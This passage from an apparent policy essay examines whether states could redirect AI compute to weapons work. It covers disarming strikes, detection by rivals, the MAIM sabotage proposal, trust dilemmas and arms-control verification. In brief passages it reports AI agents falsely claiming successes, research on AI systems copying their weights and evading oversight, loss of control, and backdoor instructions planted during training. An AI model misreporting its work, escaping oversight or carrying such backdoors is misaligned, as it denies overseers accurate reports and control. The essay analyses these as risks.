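Rivals find it hardest to copy a lead built on better industry and forces trained to use it, but such a lead grows slowly and in plain view. A lead in AI models can appear suddenly, though rivals can often match it within months. Katzke and Futerman's first condition requires a large, sudden leap, and so far AI has given no state a military lead of that kind.

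### Acting on an untested advantage

Suppose a state got far enough ahead that its advisers believed a disarming strike would work. Lalwani asks what would happen if they told the president that an AI system had found all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To order the strike, the president would have to believe them and risk the destruction of their own country's cities if they were wrong.

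If the president thinks failure would be 100 times as bad as success would be good, the attack makes sense only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent. An engineer would need about 300 tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a machine fails less than once in 100 uses, but nobody can run even one full test of a disarming strike. Fearon doubts that AI could give a reliable estimate for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no real trials, however good its simulations were. The estimate would also depend on the work of AI agents, which sometimes report successes they haven't achieved.

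An attacker could test more of the plan than this suggests. It could practise on its own submarines, whose positions it knows, or secretly track a rival's submarine for two months and check that it came home on the predicted day. After a few years of this, it might have good reason to trust its sensors in peacetime. It still couldn't know what the rival had saved for a war, such as decoys it had never switched on or orders to scatter its launchers along unfamiliar roads. The attacker would also have to hit every target within minutes, and it couldn't rehearse that by tracking them.

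Drawing on Bostrom's point about caution, a member of KatjaGrace's reading group said that a government would almost certainly refuse an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, though an AI system with different goals might accept. After 1945, when the danger of retaliation was far smaller, the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union.

To pressure its rival into giving in without attacking, a state would have to make a believable threat, which means revealing something about what it could do. The rival could then move its submarines, replace its codes and look for the flaw, and the advantage would start to disappear. If the state kept its capability secret, it could save the advantage for a war but not use it to threaten the rival. Its leaders might attack at worse odds if they thought the rival was about to strike first.

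## How rivals could respond, and the risks to the state itself

The fifth premise is that rivals neither match the leading state's advantage nor stop it in time. They can't respond to a programme they don't know about, so a state that redirects compute has good reason to do so secretly. But a rival that sees only part of a secret programme may assume the worst, and secrecy will make it harder for the state's own legislators and scientists to catch mistakes.

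### What a rival could see

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and need cooling equipment that satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the work chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues, in five years a site just small enough to escape notice will be able to do about ten times as much work as one can today.

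A state can redirect compute without building anything, though. A data centre uses about the same amount of power whether it is answering customers' questions or simulating missiles. A rival can use satellites to find the chips, but not to see what they are being used for.

Customers might notice that they were getting less capacity. On Epoch AI's figures, the capacity to produce tokens grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, or about 11 per cent a month. If a company were growing at that rate, losing 5 per cent of its chips to the government would set it back by about two weeks, which customers could easily mistake for an ordinary shortage. Losing half would set it back by almost seven months, which would be obvious. Cutting a site off from the internet for classified work would leave another trace, but research on flaws in commercial software wouldn't leave that trace.

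A rival can also watch for AI researchers who stop publishing or move to a town near a weapons laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a carefully compartmentalised state project will probably involve many people who could reveal it. A project that uses automated researchers is less likely to leak because it needs fewer people. If each person has a one in 500 chance of talking, a project with 2,000 people has a 98 per cent chance of a leak, while a project with 50 has about a 10 per cent chance.

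Pruet and colleagues point out that because science needed people, rivals could once see some of each other's progress. They think an advance made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible to see from outside. Generous and colleagues add that the lack of public breakthroughs in other countries is not reassuring, since any country would keep one secret. Missile research becomes visible again when engineers start flight tests, usually years before the missile enters service, but a cyber weapon may stay hidden until someone uses it.

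Rivals can therefore raise false alarms or miss real advances. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence. He also recalls that DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed relatively little computing. False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose one in 20 unusual chip movements is for weapons. If analysts recognise 90 per cent of these and wrongly suspect 20 per cent of the others, about four in five of their alarms will be false.

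### Matching the effort or stealing the results

A rival that discovers the programme can redirect its own compute, but it doesn't need as many chips as the leader to pose a threat. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, point out that Ukraine's forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on modest hardware. They also describe a Chinese-made image dataset for training a model to find the radars and missiles on American and allied destroyers. A state with few chips could similarly build narrow models to find weaknesses in the leader's new weapons.

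A rival could also prepare more ways to retaliate. Generous and colleagues recommend this to the United States, which has developed many weapons that it chose not to deploy. An enemy would need different methods to defeat these than to defeat the weapons it now deploys. They think that by constantly innovating, the United States could probably always keep some way to inflict unacceptable damage in response, but they admit that this might start an arms race. Russia and China could follow the same advice.

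Rivals could steal the results for less than it would cost to do the research themselves. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a dilemma for a state trying to prevent this, because tighter security makes it harder for rivals to keep up by spying but gives them more reason to attack. Strict security could also put off talented researchers and concentrate the work in a few places, where it would be easier to destroy.

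### The mutual sabotage proposal

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

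A state that detected a rival's dangerous AI project would start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks. If the project continued, the state could escalate to missile strikes on data centres, and eventually to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss these steps in advance, accept inspections and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

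Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that MAIM therefore doesn't need retaliation, or even proof of who carried out the sabotage.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney assumes the United States leads in AI and divides the argument for deterrence into three claims: China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, it responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney's personal judgement is that these claims have probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the previous ones hold, which gives about 25 per cent for all three.

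Critics object most to the idea of a red line, meaning an activity that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest setting it at the point where a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without human help. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, replies that companies will approach this point gradually and that a foreign government would struggle to tell when they had passed it. He also finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

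Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. No rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly which attack would bring a military response. They also expect the final stage of AI development to last months or years, which would leave time to act. This is a fair reply for superintelligence, but it would be much harder to define which weapons research should provoke a response. Every major power designs missiles with computers, so none could credibly threaten to bomb every data centre used for that work.

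Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restart training from a saved copy, and he notes that even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. Delay could still matter. If a state is six months ahead and each attack sets it back two months, three attacks erase its lead, unless it sets its rival back as much.

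Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are more fragile than this. Data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, the supply of chips is easy to interrupt, and protecting both would divert money and time from research. Sabotage would be less effective once AI had designed a weapon, because engineers can keep copies of the design elsewhere, so a rival would have to attack early, when it knew least about the programme.

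Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project, since it would lose about as much by giving the project up as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that escalating attacks could at least push the state towards less dangerous methods, and that the danger of war comes from the race itself rather than from their proposal. They are right that governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had written about it. But a declared policy might make governments quicker to use it, because they look weak if they make a public threat and then do nothing.

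According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for rival states to be able to see each other's AI progress and interfere with it, security must be weak enough to let them in, yet strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists and criminals. A secret weapons programme would use the strongest security it could get, which would make it harder for rivals to see its progress or interfere.

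### When the weaker state might attack

Pruet and colleagues describe two countries, one permanently behind the other in AI. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the weaker state can wait or attack the leader's AI. The weaker state does better to wait if more resources bring only gradual gains, but it may do better to attack if the gains are abrupt and decisive.

They give no numbers, so the table uses invented ones, which show the weaker state's losses on a scale from 0 to 100. An attack has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the leader's programme, with a loss of 30, and a 40 per cent chance of failing, with a loss of 100. The average loss is therefore 58.

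| The weaker state's choice | Loss if the leader's gains are gradual | Loss if they are abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 90 |
| Attack | 58 | 58 |

If the weaker state doesn't know which kind of gains to expect, it should attack once it thinks the chance of abrupt gains is above 60 per cent. Suppose the leader protects its data centres so well that an attack has only a 20 per cent chance of success. The average loss from attacking rises to 86, and the weaker state should wait unless it thinks the chance of abrupt gains is above 95 per cent. But those defences take time to build, which gives the weaker state a reason to attack before they are ready.

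The weaker state acts on its beliefs, which may be wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller stresses that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. A leader who convinces the legislature to fund a programme by promising a decisive advantage may therefore also convince the rival. Suppose that, compared with agreeing to parity, the leader would gain 50 from an unopposed programme and lose 150 if the rival attacked. The programme is worth starting only if the chance of attack is below 25 per cent, and each convincing sign of success raises that chance.

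Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals could fail to understand what is at stake, but then there would be little reason to race. The state could hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work. Or its rivals could believe they might win the race themselves, which requires it to be dangerously close. A weapons programme that uses existing chips would be easier to hide than the huge data centres Katzke and Futerman have in mind, so secrecy is more likely to work for it.

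Redirected compute probably fits the intermediate case that Pruet and colleagues call "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas. A rival might watch the leader's missiles improve slowly and miss a sudden advance in cyber weapons. Or it might see the cyber advance and wrongly assume that everything else had improved as much.

History gives some reason to expect restraint. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but decided against it. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be much riskier than either. Delaney also notes that missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside what governments now consider acceptable, although cyberattacks are already common.

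### Trust and bargaining

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do so, and to race if it doesn't. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whether or not the other does.

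How much a state needs to trust its rival depends on how much it would gain by racing alone. If racing alone is worth *r* and the other payoffs stay the same, a state should hold back when it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than 1/(11 − *r*).

| Value of racing alone | Chance of the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|
| 2, as in Katzke and Futerman's example | 11% |
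| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | No chance is high enough |

Racing alone is worth so little in their example because they expect it to lead to war, an AI that escapes control or the end of democracy at home. A programme to build better drones carries much less risk of these outcomes, so it is closer to the bottom of the table. States would find it harder to agree to give up such a programme, but they would also lose less if they failed to agree. A programme meant to disarm a nuclear power is closer to the top, provided its leaders take the dangers seriously.

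Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America holds back. Because it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it would go ahead. It would hold back if an agreement made the Chinese project much less likely.

The weaker state could therefore offer limits on its own programme. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to use sabotage, it would probably accept such limits in exchange for American ones. The leading state's promises would be harder to trust, because nobody could enforce them once it had a decisive advantage. One idea is to train the leading state's AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a model without this rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would restrict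 itself that much. The two states would do better to bargain early, while each can still hurt the other.

### Risks to the state itself

Even if no rival responds, the programme could fail because people can't check enough of its work. Suppose AI agents design 2,000 parts of a weapon, and each part has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw that ordinary tests miss. The chance that the weapon contains at least one such flaw is 86 per cent. If experts inspect a random half of the parts and fix every flaw they find, the chance is still 63 per cent. Human engineers make mistakes too, but every copy of an AI-designed weapon, and perhaps several different weapons, could share a flaw that came from the same model, and the state might not discover it until its first battle.

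Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden instructions into American models during training, or just claim that it had. The claim alone could stop American commanders from trusting their own systems, and it would be hard to disprove. The United States could have different models check each other's work and keep people in charge of the most important parts, but both precautions would use up some of the time that AI had saved.

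The state could also lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that anyone who believes AI would give a state a decisive advantage should also think the risk is higher. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be extremely dangerous if it escaped. A decisive advantage would also require very fast progress, leaving little time to find out whether controls that worked on one model still worked on the next. A state in a hurry might also move researchers from work on controlling AI to work on making it more capable.

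The danger is smaller with the models of December 2026, which can't defeat an army. But a weapons programme would remove many of their usual safeguards, give them tools for breaking into computers and let few outsiders test them. Generous and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI systems could copy their own weights, rent cloud servers and evade oversight, and they warn that nobody may be able to deter an AI that did so. Keeping the models on isolated computers would greatly reduce this risk for missile research, but it wouldn't help once the state sends an AI agent into a rival's network.

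Finally, a few officials could gain control of the compute and the weapons it produced. Cyber weapons and tools of persuasion can be used at home as well as abroad. Katzke and Futerman warn that a small group in control of superintelligence could overpower the rest of its country. Earlier weapons programmes needed thousands of scientists and engineers, some of whom might refuse to take part or talk to a journalist. Automated researchers don't resign in protest the way some Google employees did over Project Maven.

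Katzke and Futerman suggest that AI, like a soldier, may need to refuse illegal orders. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it would be to agree on this, since the Pentagon feared that a model might refuse orders the Pentagon considered lawful. A government could reduce the danger more simply by having one agency run the data centre and another approve its projects, and by letting legislators with clearance read the records. These checks would slow the programme a little, and leaders who expected a war would be tempted to drop them.

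### What an agreement could verify

States could verify how many chips exist and where they are more easily than how they are used. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into finding existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring the registered sites. Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Finding existing chips is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has matched only about 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner.

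At a registered site, inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the declaration. This might reveal a large secret training run. But inspectors would need to see the data to tell a missile simulation from an airliner simulation, and that could give away military secrets or a company's designs. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this conflict between openness and security is the main reason arms control is rare.

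Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are closely connected. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI recognisable, such as using separate hardware. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence, since they expect it to need enormous data centres that look different from most civilian ones. Compute redirected from AI research to weapons development has no such distinguishing feature.

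A modest agreement could still help. States could declare how many chips their weapons laboratories have and let inspectors count them without seeing the work. Inspectors could also check that commercial data centres were still serving their customers. These checks would make it difficult to hide a large, sudden shift of computing power to weapons work, but a small cyber programme would escape notice. Gupta and Reddie argue that the amount of compute is a poor guide to danger and would rather test what AI systems can do. But no state would willingly let a rival test its best military models.

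*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends measures that need no inspectors. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it down. If several countries did this, each would have less to fear from another's breakthrough and less reason to attack early.

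Governments have made more progress on rules for weapons than on rules for research. After 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start drawing up international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

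The talks concern weapons partly because the law of war does. Gupta and Reddie explain that a weapon's legality under that law depends on its effects and how armed forces use it, and that one of the law's main treaties requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Lawyers can ask whether a drone can tell a soldier from a civilian, but they have little to judge while a model is still searching through possible designs. A treaty can also ban development. The Biological Weapons Convention has done so since 1975, but it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme despite it. The rules under discussion in Geneva also wouldn't cover many of the weapons that redirected compute might produce. For example, a missile designed by AI isn't an autonomous weapon if a person chooses the target and fires it.
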